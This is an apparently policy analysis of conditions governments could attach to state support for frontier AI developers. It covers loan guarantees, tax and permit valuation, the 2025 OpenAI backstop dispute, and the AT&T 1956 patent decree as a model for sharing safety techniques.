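# Conditions the public could attach to state support for frontier AI developers

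## State support for AI developers and what a condition is

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. To train and run these models, it needs data centres, power stations to supply them, and land for both. Governments influence nearly all of this because they own land, issue permits, set tax rules, lend money, buy software and write the laws under which people can sue. A company receives state support when a government uses one of these powers to give it something of value that the government is not obliged to give. A condition is something the company must do, allow or hand over in return.

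Governments attached conditions to support for companies before the AI industry existed. South Korea and Taiwan tied cheap credit and tax breaks to export targets in the 1960s, and the American chip subsidies of 2022 limited how much recipients could spend on buying back their own shares. *Industrial Policy with Conditionalities* (Mazzucato and Rodrik, 2023) cites both cases. Frontier AI has revived the subject because the sums are so large. OpenAI alone had committed to spending nearly $1.4 trillion over eight years, according to *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office.

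### What governments give, and what companies have only asked for

*Reject the Bailout for AI Firms*, by the AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, has a useful list of what the US government already provides. The Department of Energy (2026) has published the outline of a land deal in Ohio. A letter to the White House from OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), contains many of the requests that Washington has not granted.

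| Form of support | Example | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Defense Department awards of 2025 to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million; a wider push for federal agencies to adopt AI (AI Now Institute) | Exists |
| Federal land | Lease of a former uranium enrichment site in Pike County, Ohio, for a data-centre campus (Department of Energy) | Exists |
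| Faster permits | Executive order of July 2025 on permits for data centres (AI Now Institute) | Exists; a permitting bill was before Congress in November |
| Depreciation rules | Immediate deduction of the full cost of servers and other equipment, under the tax law of July 2025 | Exists; a tax credit for AI data centres is only a request (Lehane) |
| Export promotion | Executive order of July 2025 on exports of American AI, and a State Department "concierge" service since February 2026 (AI Now Institute) | Exists |
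| Loan guarantees | A federal promise to repay lenders on a developer's data centres | Not given; federal credit exists for power plants and the grid |
| Protection from state law or liability | Exemption from state AI safety laws for developers that work with a federal testing centre (Lehane) | Only a request |

Much of this support reaches the developer indirectly. In Ohio, the Department of Energy leases its land to an affiliate of SB Energy, an infrastructure company backed by SoftBank. SB Energy will own the data centre, and OpenAI will rent it. Federal credit is similarly indirect. The federal government backed a $1 billion loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which is to power Microsoft's data centres. It also lent $3.26 billion for roughly 100 transmission projects in Texas (Patteson, 2026, *Trump finalizes $3 billion loan to upgrade Texas grid*). This makes conditions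 awkward to draft, because the party that signs with the government is a landlord or a utility. A term about how OpenAI tests its models would have to be passed on through OpenAI's lease with the data centre's owner.

The forms of support also differ in how easily a government can attach conditions to them. A company ordinarily deducts the cost of a server over several years. Under the 2025 rule it deducts the full cost in the first year, so the total deduction stays the same but the tax saving comes sooner, much like an interest-free loan from the Treasury. The company signs no agreement to get the deduction, and only Congress could add a condition. With a lease or a contract, an official can write conditions into the draft. More leases are on the way. The Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* named four more federal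 sites, in Idaho, at Oak Ridge, at Paducah and on the Savannah River.

Permits fall somewhere between the two. *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, 2026) argues that the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, the permitting bill before Congress in November 2026, is full of giveaways to the AI sector. If so, legislators could also use the bill to ask for something in return.

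Congress had apparently not protected AI developers from state AI safety laws by 3 August 2026. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) recorded only one enacted statute among the bills it followed to that date, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent. The law firm selects which bills to track, so Congress may have passed others, but the firm would probably have included a statute that overrode state AI safety laws.

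### The argument over a federal backstop

The public dispute about loan guarantees began with the letter Lehane sent on 27 October 2025 to Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The letter was mainly about electricity. By Lehane's figures, China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States added 51, and he wanted a national target of 100 gigawatts a year. He also wanted Congress to extend the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, a tax credit for chip factories, to grid equipment, AI servers and AI data centres. He asked the government to offer grants, loans or loan guarantees to expand the supply of transformers, copper, electrical steel and similar goods. His other requests were quicker environmental reviews and a federal reserve of raw materials.

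The later dispute was about who would have received each kind of support. Lehane requested the loan guarantees for industrial suppliers, but the tax credit would have gone to data centres, including OpenAI's own.

Nine days later, on 5 November, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that a backstop "can really drop the cost of the financing". She said lenders would also accept a higher loan-to-value ratio, which means they would fund a larger share of each project. (A company building a $10 billion data centre must find $4 billion elsewhere at a ratio of 60 per cent, and $2 billion at 80 per cent.) When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop, Friar said, "Exactly." By that night she had retracted the remark, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop and that the word had "muddied the point". Quartz's *OpenAI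 walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree* describes the retraction.

On Thursday, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers" (Bloomberg, *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn't Want a Government Bailout for AI*, 2025). He acknowledged that OpenAI had discussed guarantees for chip factories with the government, though it had not formally applied for them, according to Reuters' *OpenAI discussed government loan guarantees for chip plants, not data centers* (2025). He also suggested that governments might build and own AI infrastructure themselves, as long as they also kept the gains (The Standard, *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure*).

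David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, responded the same day that there would be no federal bailout. In a post carried by WMBD Radio, he wrote that the country had at least five major frontier companies and added, "If one fails, others will take its place." Unnamed officials said on Friday that the administration had no plans to consider a backstop, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

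Critics, including the AI commentator Gary Marcus, then contrasted Lehane's letter with Altman's denial. Altman replied that the proposals were for the whole sector, not OpenAI in particular (The Decoder, 2025). His denial is accurate if read narrowly, because Lehane had not asked for guarantees on OpenAI's data centres. A broader claim that OpenAI wanted no public money would be false, because the tax credit would have cut the cost of its own buildings. Guarantees for transformer manufacturers would also help an AI developer that is waiting two years for a transformer.

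On 18 November, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Sacks and Kratsios (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). She asked what assistance they planned to give AI companies, whether they had discussed a backstop with any company, and how taxpayers would share in the benefits of a backstop. Warren wrote that OpenAI had sought guarantees under the Defense Production Act (a law for financing essential industries) that could prop up its data centres. That overstates the request, since Lehane had named the Act in connection with grid components and raw materials. Her office says the White House never replied. On 29 January 2026 she wrote to Altman, giving him until 13 February to explain how OpenAI would meet its commitments and when it would turn to taxpayers for help. The company had lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025, and in Warren's view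 it was "privatizing profits" while looking for ways to make the public bear the losses.

Nobody has since obtained a federal guarantee for a frontier developer's data centres. In June, Warren and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to collect data on financial companies' exposure to AI, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren and Blumenthal Introduce the AI Bubble Transparency Act* (2026). That same month, discussion in Washington shifted from guarantees to ownership. *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026) reports that President Trump spoke of a "partnership" in which the public might receive pieces of the companies, and that officials had held preliminary talks with executives about shares.

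In August the chipmaker Nvidia, a private company, provided the kind of support Friar had wanted from the government. It agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments on the Ohio campus, as Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) reported. As a commercial guarantor, Nvidia attached a condition as a matter of course, and became the site's exclusive supplier of AI computing equipment (Nvidia, 2026).

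Although administration officials ruled out a backstop in November 2025, the administration's permitting order of July 2025 had already proposed financial support for qualifying data-centre projects, as AI Now points out.

### What makes a term a condition

Mazzucato and Rodrik use "condition" more strictly than most people do. A government that subsidises exports will get more exports, and one that subsidises capital will get more investment. Neither result counts as a condition, because the subsidy directly rewards it. A condition requires the firm to do something further that it would normally regard as a cost, such as training workers or cleaning up its production. By this standard, SB Energy's undertaking to pay for a faster clean-up of the old uranium site is a condition of the federal lease in Ohio, but the new data centre is not, because the land is leased for that purpose.

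A government can demand the behaviour before it grants support, and choose among applicants on that basis, or it can grant support first and make further support depend on what the firm does next. Eligibility rules are a borderline case. A rule that only small firms may apply is not a condition, because it changes nobody's conduct, but a rule that only firms with clean technology may apply can lead a firm to adopt that technology.

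Lehane's letter contains a bargain of this type, although the argument over the backstop got far more attention. He proposed that Congress support developers by shielding them from state laws on frontier-model safety, on the condition that they partner with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests such models. The public might not have gained much from this. Mazzucato and Rodrik's basic test is whether a condition gets a firm to do something it would not have done anyway. OpenAI had already signed a testing agreement with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024, so for OpenAI, at least, the condition would have required almost nothing new.

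A condition differs from a law in that the company can say no. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires every large frontier developer to publish a safety framework, whether or not the state has given it anything. A developer that turns down conditional support owes nothing. This limits how demanding conditions can be, because a company will decline if they burden it more than the support benefits it, and the public will then get neither what the support was meant to achieve nor what the conditions required. Like a law, a tax is compulsory, but it yields only money. Public shareholding could be compulsory too. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would establish 50 per cent public ownership of AI companies, and no company could refuse. The talks that Ma described, by contrast, concerned shares that companies would hand over voluntarily. Those shares would be a condition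 only if the government gave the companies something in exchange, such as a loan guarantee or a lease; otherwise they would be a gift.

Mazzucato and Rodrik sort conditions by the kind of behaviour they target:

- Access: the public can obtain the resulting product on fair and affordable terms. The firm might cap its prices, or license its patents and know-how to others.
- Directionality: the firm steers its work towards a public goal. Their example is net-zero emissions; a developer might have to spend a set share of its computing power on safety research.
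- Profit-sharing: the government takes royalties or equity, so that it gains if the firm does.
- Reinvestment: the firm puts its profits into research or worker training instead of paying them out to shareholders.

Mazzucato and Rodrik's scheme comes from ordinary industrial policy, and none of its four categories covers a right for outside examiners to inspect a frontier AI developer's models and security. They treat inspection as a means, under a separate heading on whether a programme has measurable criteria and someone to check them. But the government cannot see the dangers of frontier AI from outside, so inspection may be what it most wants in return for its support.

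They also ask of any programme whether its terms are fixed for every firm or open to negotiation with each, and how the state and the firm divide losses if the project fails and gains if it succeeds. The second question is a more general version of Warren's question about the backstop. They warn that a "shopping list" of conditions can stifle innovation, and prefer setting a clear goal and letting the firm choose how to meet it.

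All this is a way of describing bargains, and Mazzucato and Rodrik say they did not aim to measure whether the conditions in their case studies had any effect. Venugopalan notes that the paper has since appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, but it still only describes the options and gives no evidence that a particular one works.

### Refuse, bargain or legislate

Some people reject a bargain because they oppose any state support. AI Now wants the government to make clear that it will not tolerate a bailout, and offers its list of conditions for data centres only as a second best. The Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) urges Democrats to reject public funds for a rescue "under any circumstance". Sherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the Open Markets Institute, calls on policymakers to prepare now to resist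 demands for a bailout. On the right, Kyrylenko (2026), in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, objects that public stakes in AI companies would concentrate still more power in Washington.

Sacks also opposes bailouts, but AI Now objects to support that he favors. In the post where he ruled out a rescue, Sacks said that the administration wanted to make permits and power generation easier to get. AI Now counts the permitting order as part of a bailout that has already begun. This stretches its own definition of a bailout as support to prevent a collapse, but the complaint is fair, because a government can refuse every rescue and still give developers a great deal of help.

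Sacks's argument from competition works if a single developer fails through its own mistakes. It works less well if several get into trouble together, and the Ohio deal makes that easier to imagine. If OpenAI stopped paying its rent, up to $105 billion of obligations could fall to the company that also sells chips to many of OpenAI's rivals. Warren suspects a deliberate strategy of entanglement that would force the government to step in. Whether or not she is right about the motive, a government that had ruled out a rescue would find it hard to keep refusing during a crisis. If it then lent in a hurry, it would have little time to negotiate terms.

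Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025) that if the public finances AI infrastructure, the owners must open it to others on fair and nondiscriminatory terms. He draws the lesson from the land grants and loans that built the American railroads. Warren is closer to this view than her letters might suggest. She calls tax credits and loan guarantees important tools, but objects to using them where taxpayers carry the risk while executives and investors take the gains. Mazzucato and Rodrik add that conditions turn a handout into a deal. They argue that a state that asks for nothing is more likely to end up serving business, in reply to the worry that close dealings let companies capture the officials who supervise them.

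The remaining position is to legislate for all developers. Sanders defends his bill partly because it would let the government block decisions that could harm Americans, whether or not a company wanted state support. The history Wheeler cites also supports this position, since Congress eventually had to regulate all the railroads in 1887 to deal with what its subsidies had created. The developers' reply, in Lehane's letter, is that federal rules should not run ahead of agreed technical standards and that differing state rules would slow American companies down. Sacks, who had left his White House post by June 2026, instead warned conservatives that government ownership would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already in progress, and that a central government AI would hold "totalistic power" over information. His objection applies most strongly to public ownership, but it also applies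 to any condition that gives officials a say over how a model behaves.

Unlike a condition on state support, legislation also binds companies that want nothing from the state. The software executive Matt Calkins told Quartz that most AI spending comes from a few firms rich enough to lose the money. Such firms can decline state support, so a safety rule that fails if even one developer ignores it belongs in a statute. Bargaining has the more modest advantage of speed. AI companies are receiving land, contracts and permits now, and an agency with a lease to sign can often ask for something in return without waiting for Congress. If agencies give support without conditions because a good law would be better, the public has neither conditions nor a law until Congress passes one.

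Whether a particular bargain is worth making depends on the burden it places on the developer, taxpayers and rival companies. The developer can lose staff time and revenue, and may have to show secrets to inspectors or share them with competitors. Taxpayers fund the support and the compliance checks, and under a guarantee they repay the lenders if the borrower defaults. Conditions may also increase the amount of support needed, because a developer facing costly terms will hold out for more. Rivals can be put at a disadvantage even though they are not party to the deal. A developer with cheap public credit can undercut one that borrows at market rates, and terms that a company of OpenAI's size can absorb may be too much for a smaller firm. Nvidia's condition in Ohio affected rivals in a similar way, though the deal was private. Whatever it saved OpenAI in financing, it closed eight gigawatts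 of computing capacity to every other chipmaker.

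## What the support is worth and how much it can buy

A developer's acceptance limit is the point at which the conditions cost it more than the support is worth. Whoever designs the bargain has to estimate this limit first, by calculating how much better off the company would be with the support than without it. The result should be a single present value, because a dollar saved ten years from now is worth less than a dollar saved this year.

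Only what the conditions cost the company counts toward the limit. Letting government testers examine a model might cost a developer $50 million in staff time and delay, and be worth many times that to the public. Such a condition uses up very little of the limit. The developer also knows its own finances far better than the official negotiating with it, and has a strong incentive to understate the value of the support and exaggerate the cost of the conditions. An official who has estimated both independently is harder to mislead.

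### A guarantee on a $20 billion loan

Suppose a developer wants to borrow $20 billion for ten years, paying interest annually and repaying the principal at the end. Assume that lenders would charge 9 per cent without a federal guarantee and 6 per cent with one, because the Treasury would repay them if the developer defaulted. The guarantee would then save the developer 3 per cent of $20 billion, or $600 million, every year.

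Ten savings of $600 million add up to $6 billion, but most of that money arrives late. Discounted at 9 per cent, the rate at which the developer can borrow, the first year's saving is worth $550 million today and the tenth year's only $253 million. All ten together are worth:

$600 million × (1 − 1.09⁻¹⁰) ÷ 0.09 ≈ $3.85 billion

A $20 billion guarantee can buy conditions that cost the developer up to $3.85 billion. Discounting at 6 per cent raises that limit to $4.4 billion. For a company that pays tax, the limit is roughly a fifth lower, because the company would lose the deductions on the interest it no longer owes.

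The two interest rates are close to what lenders have charged recently. In one financing of chips for Anthropic, investors bought $24 billion of notes at a yield of 5.75 per cent, according to The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 billion chip financing deal for Anthropic*. The chipmaker Broadcom had agreed to cover the interest if Anthropic fell short. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* notes that investors lent another $4.5 billion in the same deal without Broadcom's support. In a later $60 billion financing, the $18 billion that Broadcom did not guarantee carried 10 per cent interest, according to *Anthropic拿垃圾债评级，那OpenAI未来发债会是什么水平* by 用钱之道 (2026), a Chinese finance column relaying a press report. The difference of about four percentage points exaggerates the effect of a guarantee, because the unguaranteed debt was also junior, meaning its holders are repaid last.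 Hoffman (2026) reported in *AI fears add a 200-basis-point premium to SpaceX’s debt* that SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, agreed in October to pay as much as 8.75 per cent on part of a $40 billion private loan.

If the developer in this example has a 15 per cent chance of defaulting over the ten years, and a default would wipe out 60 per cent of the loan, the government's expected loss is 0.15 × 0.60 × $20 billion, or $1.8 billion. If the risk is spread evenly over the ten years and the Treasury borrows at 5 per cent, that loss has a present value of about $1.4 billion.

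The developer therefore gains $3.85 billion, while the government expects to lose $1.4 billion. The apparent net gain of almost $2.5 billion arises because expected losses of $180 million a year account for only 0.9 of the 3 points of extra interest that private lenders wanted. Most of the remaining 2.1 points is probably payment for market risk, the risk that the loan will go bad at the same time as everything else the lender owns.

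A slump deep enough to bankrupt a leading AI developer would probably also hurt share prices, employment and tax receipts. *当科技巨头成为“影子银行”* (冀, 2026) cites an S&P estimate that technology and AI-related activity produced about half of the growth in US private-sector output over the past year. A government that guarantees a developer's loan takes this risk over from the lenders, and taxpayers would have to pay in the years when they could least afford it.

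Some of the gap may be a real saving. Private lenders also charge for vetting borrowers and for holding loans they cannot easily resell, and the Treasury might bear those costs more cheaply. Nobody can observe how much of the 2.1-point gap is a saving of this kind.

### How the loan would look in the budget

US budget law leaves market risk out of the estimated cost of federal credit. Under the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990 (FCRA), agencies forecast the defaults, recoveries and fees on a loan, discount them at Treasury interest rates, and record the result as a cost when the government makes the commitment. The recorded cost in the example would be about $1.4 billion, or 7 per cent of the loan.

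The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which supplies Congress with budget estimates, also calculates a fair value, meaning the price that a private institution would put on the same obligation. Without the guarantee, an investor who wants a 9 per cent return would pay only $16.15 billion for a ten-year, $20 billion loan that carries 6 per cent interest. With the guarantee the loan is worth its full $20 billion. The fair value of the guarantee is therefore $3.85 billion, exactly what the developer gains, and the subsidy rate is 19 per cent. (For commercial loans CBO works differently, multiplying the expected losses by a factor that reflects what investors charge for risk, so its own figure might come out somewhat higher or lower.)

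If the government charged the developer a fee of 0.9 per cent a year, the fees would roughly cover the expected losses and the FCRA cost would drop to about zero. An agency could then present the guarantee to Congress as free, although at fair value it would still cost about $2.7 billion and the developer would be better off by that amount.

Real federal lending shows the same pattern. CBO's *Estimates of the Cost of Federal Credit Programs in 2027* puts the cost of $226 billion in loans and guarantees to businesses at $0.2 billion (0.1 per cent) under FCRA and $19.0 billion (8.4 per cent) at fair value. The Energy Department's Title 17 programme of loans for innovative technologies accounts for $7.1 billion of the fair-value cost, the largest share. The administration proposes to lend $70 billion under one part of that programme in 2027, up from $24 billion in 2026.

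People have long disagreed about which method is right. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Credit Programs* explains that supporters of fair value consider market risk a real cost of lending, which the budget should show. The case for FCRA is that a budget should record the money the government expects to pay, and the Treasury never makes a payment for market risk. That is a reasonable position for setting a budget, but fair value seems clearly better for judging a bargain because it values the government's support at the price the developer would otherwise have to pay.

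At fair value, the guarantee moves $3.85 billion from taxpayers to the developer and creates nothing by itself. The public comes out ahead only if the conditions are worth more to it than that, or if the project brings public benefits that would not have happened otherwise. Under FCRA scoring, the threshold would be $1.4 billion.

### Tax, permits, contracts and liability

The same method works for the other forms of support. The inputs below are again assumptions, and future sums are discounted at 9 per cent.

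| Form of support | Assumed case | Calculation | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate depreciation | $10 billion of servers; tax rate of 21 per cent; the alternative is to deduct the cost evenly over five years | Tax saving of $2.1 billion now, instead of $420 million now and in each of the next four years | $320 million |
| Faster permit | Data centre opens six months early; it is worth $4 billion more than it costs, and earns $2 billion a year | Six months' return on $4 billion if a delay only postpones the project; six months' earnings if the lost time never comes back | $170 million to $1 billion |
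| Contract | Government spends the full $200 million ceiling; profit margin of 20 per cent | Profit on the work | $40 million |
| Liability cap | Each year, a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident causing $50 billion of damage; cap of $10 billion for ten years | Expected damages above the cap are $40 million a year; an insurer would charge double | $510 million |

Immediate depreciation helps only companies with taxable profits. OpenAI and Anthropic have been losing money, so the deduction is of little use to them until they become profitable. Profitable owners of data centres, such as Google and Microsoft, benefit immediately, but a developer that rents from them benefits only if they lower the rent.

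A tax credit is far more generous than a faster deduction because it reduces the tax bill directly and permanently. OpenAI sought a credit for AI data centres worth up to 35 per cent of the investment, according to the Bloomberg Government opinion column *OpenAI’s Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism* (2025). On the $10 billion of servers in the table, that would be $3.5 billion, about eleven times the value of the faster deduction. Gardizy, Ramkumar and Driebusch estimate in *Nvidia in Talks With OpenAI to Guarantee $250 Billion Financing* (2026) that the whole Ohio campus could cost more than $500 billion, including chips. If all of it qualified at the full rate, the credit would come to $175 billion. Congress could ask for a great deal in exchange, and it would be strange to grant the credit without conditions.

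The value of a faster permit depends on what else is holding up the project. A developer gains nothing from getting a permit six months early if it would spend those six months waiting for electrical transformers. Officials should ask for the construction schedule before estimating what the faster permit is worth.

A company gains only the profit on a contract, so contracts are a weaker lever than their large headline values suggest. The gain is smaller still if the company could have sold the same computing power to someone else. The leading developers have revenue running at more than $40 billion a year, according to 鲍 in *OpenAI与Anthropic游说标普争取BBB-评级*, so one of them would not change how it trains its models for a $40 million profit, though it might well send the government a test report. A company may also value the contract for the reputation and later orders it brings, which the table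 does not include.

The liability figure is the least reliable of the four because nobody has a good estimate of how likely such an accident is. If the true chance is 1 in 100, the cap is worth ten times as much. The cap also leaves victims or taxpayers to bear any damage above $10 billion, and it weakens the developer's incentive to prevent an accident. Congress accepted a similar tradeoff when it limited the liability of nuclear plant operators.

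### What the company could get elsewhere

These values assume that a developer gets nothing if it refuses the government's offer. In practice it has alternatives, and the support is worth only as much as it improves on the best of them. If a private guarantor could cut the rate in the loan example from 9 to 7 per cent, the federal guarantee would lower it by only one more percentage point. That would save the developer about $1.3 billion over ten years, plus the private guarantor's fee.

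Nvidia's guarantee for the Ohio campus shows what a private backer can get in return for its support. Under the terms reported in The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings* (2026), Nvidia gets exclusive supply of the first 4.25 gigawatts of computing capacity and an option on the other 3.75. It commits to less than the headline figure of $105 billion suggests, because it pays only if OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent, and then only the shortfall that remains after the landlord, SB Energy, has tried to relet the buildings and then to sell them. OpenAI must reimburse Nvidia for any payment. OpenAI agreed to these terms, so it presumably judged that buying only Nvidia's chips, which it may have wanted anyway, was better than going without the guarantee.

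A government negotiating with OpenAI therefore has to compete with Nvidia, whose main demand is that OpenAI buy its chips. If the government's conditions are more burdensome than that, OpenAI will go to Nvidia or another guarantor like it. Google made a similar arrangement for Anthropic in July, according to The Next Web.

Private guarantors have limits, though. Fortune's *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in 145 billion lower* (2026) reported that Nvidia had considered a guarantee of about $250 billion before settling on $105 billion. Nvidia's shares fell 5 per cent when news of the larger figure came out. Its guarantee also covers only finished buildings, and Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) adds that it takes effect only once financing, land, power and chip purchases are under way. In *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, Brill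 (2026) says credit investors increasingly prefer completed projects to ones still under construction. Brill manages bond portfolios at Invesco that may hold this debt, so he has an interest in better terms for lenders. A government that wants the most leverage per dollar of risk could guarantee the construction period, when public support would be hardest to replace but the public would also be most likely to lose money.

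Developers can also seek support from other governments. Texas, Nevada, Ohio and Wisconsin routinely give data centres cheap land and long exemptions from property tax, according to Bloomberg Government. A developer that dislikes one state's terms can therefore build in another. Foreign money, however, has given Washington more to bargain with, because the US government owns the gas plant that Japan is financing for the Ohio campus under a trade deal.

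### Why Google is harder to bargain with

Google's parent, Alphabet, can borrow cheaply without state support. Brill puts the average extra interest that highly rated US companies pay over Treasuries at a little under 0.8 of a percentage point. Even if Alphabet paid that average, a federal guarantee on $20 billion could save it no more than about $160 million a year, which over ten years, discounted at 6 per cent, is worth $1.2 billion. That is less than a third of what the developer in the example gained. Alphabet would therefore be sensible to refuse conditions that the developer, a weaker borrower, would accept.

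The large technology companies are under more financial strain than they were. S&P expects six of them (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX) to make $1.3 trillion in capital investments in 2027, nearly three times the 2025 figure, according to 冀. Amazon spent $42.4 billion more than its operations brought in over the twelve months to September. Alphabet has borrowed $45 billion in dollars and about $35 billion in other currencies this year, and Brill expects the group of large data-centre companies to run a combined cash shortfall of about $200 billion in 2027, before returning to surplus by 2029. A rise in borrowing costs would make federal credit more attractive to all of them, but so far lenders have remained willing to lend.

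OpenAI and Anthropic depend on credit more than Alphabet does. According to 用钱之道, OpenAI has no investment-grade rating, the grade that marks a borrower as fairly safe, and the market expects Anthropic to be rated below investment grade too. A loan guarantee therefore gives the government influence over the companies that need to borrow but little over Alphabet, and its conditions could end up binding the weaker competitors but not the strongest one.

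Power and land are different, because money alone cannot produce them quickly. While OpenAI was negotiating for the Ohio site, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic all spoke to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about it, according to Gardizy and colleagues. Lutnick had a say in who would get the government-controlled electricity. When four companies want the same site, the government can ask each what it would accept in return, and to win, even a company with plenty of cash has to offer more than the runner-up would.

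### When to ask

The government has the most leverage just before it commits. Once it has guaranteed a loan, it cannot withdraw the promise without hurting the lenders who relied on it, and it has only the influence the contract allows. It can keep some leverage by releasing the support in stages. In the example, it might guarantee $5 billion at a time and offer each new portion only if the developer has met its conditions so far. The developer reasonably fears that officials will add new demands once its building is half finished, so it will accept staging more readily if the contract lists the tests in advance.

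A failing company has the highest acceptance limit. Its owners would lose nearly everything in a bankruptcy, so they should agree to almost any terms that leave them something. But the government's alternative, letting the company fail, also gets worse. S&P estimates that OpenAI accounts for about half of the $638 billion of future business that customers have contracted with Oracle, according to 鲍. S&P cut Oracle this summer to the lowest investment-grade rating. OpenAI's negotiators would know about Oracle's exposure, so a government that wants strict terms in a rescue would do better to publish them before any company needs rescuing.

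The government can lose its leverage over a healthy borrower as the borrower's credit improves. Bankers for the leading developers have been lobbying the rating agencies for investment-grade ratings, which would let insurers and other cautious institutions buy the companies' bonds. Nvidia's guarantee ends if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory rating. A public guarantee might not last much longer in practice, because the developer could refinance without it, much as several banks repaid their 2008 rescue money early to escape its restrictions.

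Suppose the developer in the example expects to refinance on its own credit after three years. It then expects only three years of savings, worth about $1.5 billion today, rather than the full $3.85 billion. If the conditions end when the guarantee does, the public gets three years of inspections when it may have planned on ten. If they last ten years regardless, the developer will compare the cost of all ten years with $1.5 billion, and may well turn down the guarantee.

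## Requiring developers to share safety techniques

A government that guarantees a developer's loan may have leverage for only a few years, so it should look for conditions that the developer can meet early and cannot undo. One such condition is sharing safety techniques, which are methods for making an AI system safer, rather than more capable, or for testing whether it is safe. If OpenAI taught its rivals a safety technique in the first year of a guarantee, they would still know it after OpenAI refinanced the loan in the third.

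The best evidence on how a sharing requirement might work comes from American industry in the 1940s and 1950s, when companies shared their patents and know-how under government pressure or in return for government money.

### What AT&T gave up in 1956

In 1949 the US government sued AT&T for monopolising telephone equipment. AT&T and its subsidiaries, the Bell System, controlled 98 per cent of the country's long-distance telephone facilities and 85 per cent of the local ones. The Bell operating companies bought all their equipment from AT&T's manufacturer, Western Electric. The government wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split the manufacturer into three competing firms.

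The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree (a court-approved settlement) that let AT&T keep Western Electric and the telephone monopoly. AT&T gave up the royalties on its 7,820 existing patents, which made up 1.3 per cent of all American patents then in force and included the transistor and the solar cell. It could charge reasonable royalties on later patents but had to license them to anyone who applied. It also agreed to stay out of every business except telecommunications.

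AT&T had suggested much of this itself. The Defense Department relied on Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, and lobbied against a break-up. The attorney general then asked AT&T for concessions it could make "with no real injury", and in 1954 it offered to license its patents. Investors apparently thought the terms would do the company little harm. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, show that AT&T's shares gained about 11 per cent relative to other large companies in early 1954, as settlement talks got going, and kept that gain when the decree arrived. A company facing a break-up should be willing to accept very demanding terms, but the government settled for much milder ones.

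AT&T also appears to have delayed patents so that it could still charge royalties on them. Patents published before 24 January 1956 became free, while later ones could still earn royalties. From the first half of 1955, AT&T's applications began to take longer to get through the patent office than similar applications from other companies.

### What free patents did for other inventors

Watzinger and colleagues studied whether other companies invented more once they could use Bell's patents for free. Nobody keeps a register of follow-on inventions, so they counted citations to those patents. An inventor who builds on an earlier patent has to cite it, even if using it costs nothing.

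The study matched each Bell patent published before the lawsuit began with patents from other companies that had the same publication year, technology class and number of citations up to 1949. The comparison covered 4,533 Bell patents and 70,180 patents from other companies. The two groups collected citations at almost the same rate until 1954, and then the Bell patents pulled ahead. From 1955 to 1960, other companies cited the average Bell patent about 0.135 times a year. Without the decree, the figure would have been about 0.115, so follow-on innovation rose by 17 per cent.

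Across all the freed patents, that comes to roughly 1,000 extra citations. Watzinger and colleagues value the additional inventions at $5.7 billion, an upper bound that assumes none of them would have existed without the decree.

Most of the increase came from newcomers, meaning firms and individual inventors that had filed their first patent less than ten years earlier and held fewer than ten patents in 1949. Citations from this group rose by 32 per cent, while citations from everyone else rose by only 6 per cent, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Before 1956, Bell had charged royalties of 1 to 6 per cent of sales and preferred to swap licences with companies that had patents of their own, but start-ups had few to offer.

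Innovation did not rise in telephone equipment, the industry the lawsuit was about. Manufacturers could now copy Bell's designs, but they had hardly anyone to sell to, because AT&T's operating companies bought from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones. In the journal version of the study, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) again found a lasting increase in innovation only outside telecommunications.

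The matching deals well with the concern that Bell's technologies were about to spread anyway. General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse already had licences, so they gained nothing from the decree, and they did not start citing Bell's patents more. If a general boom in electronics had caused the rise in citations, citations by these three companies should have risen too.

However, the study cannot separate the effects of the decree's parts. AT&T freed its patents and withdrew from every other market at the same time, so a small electronics firm in 1957 could use a Bell patent for free and also knew that Bell would never compete with it. If the protection from competition had mattered most, General Electric and RCA should have responded to it too, but large companies hardly responded to the decree at all, so their lack of response does not settle the question. An AI developer that shares a safety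 technique, by contrast, will still compete with the companies that receive it.

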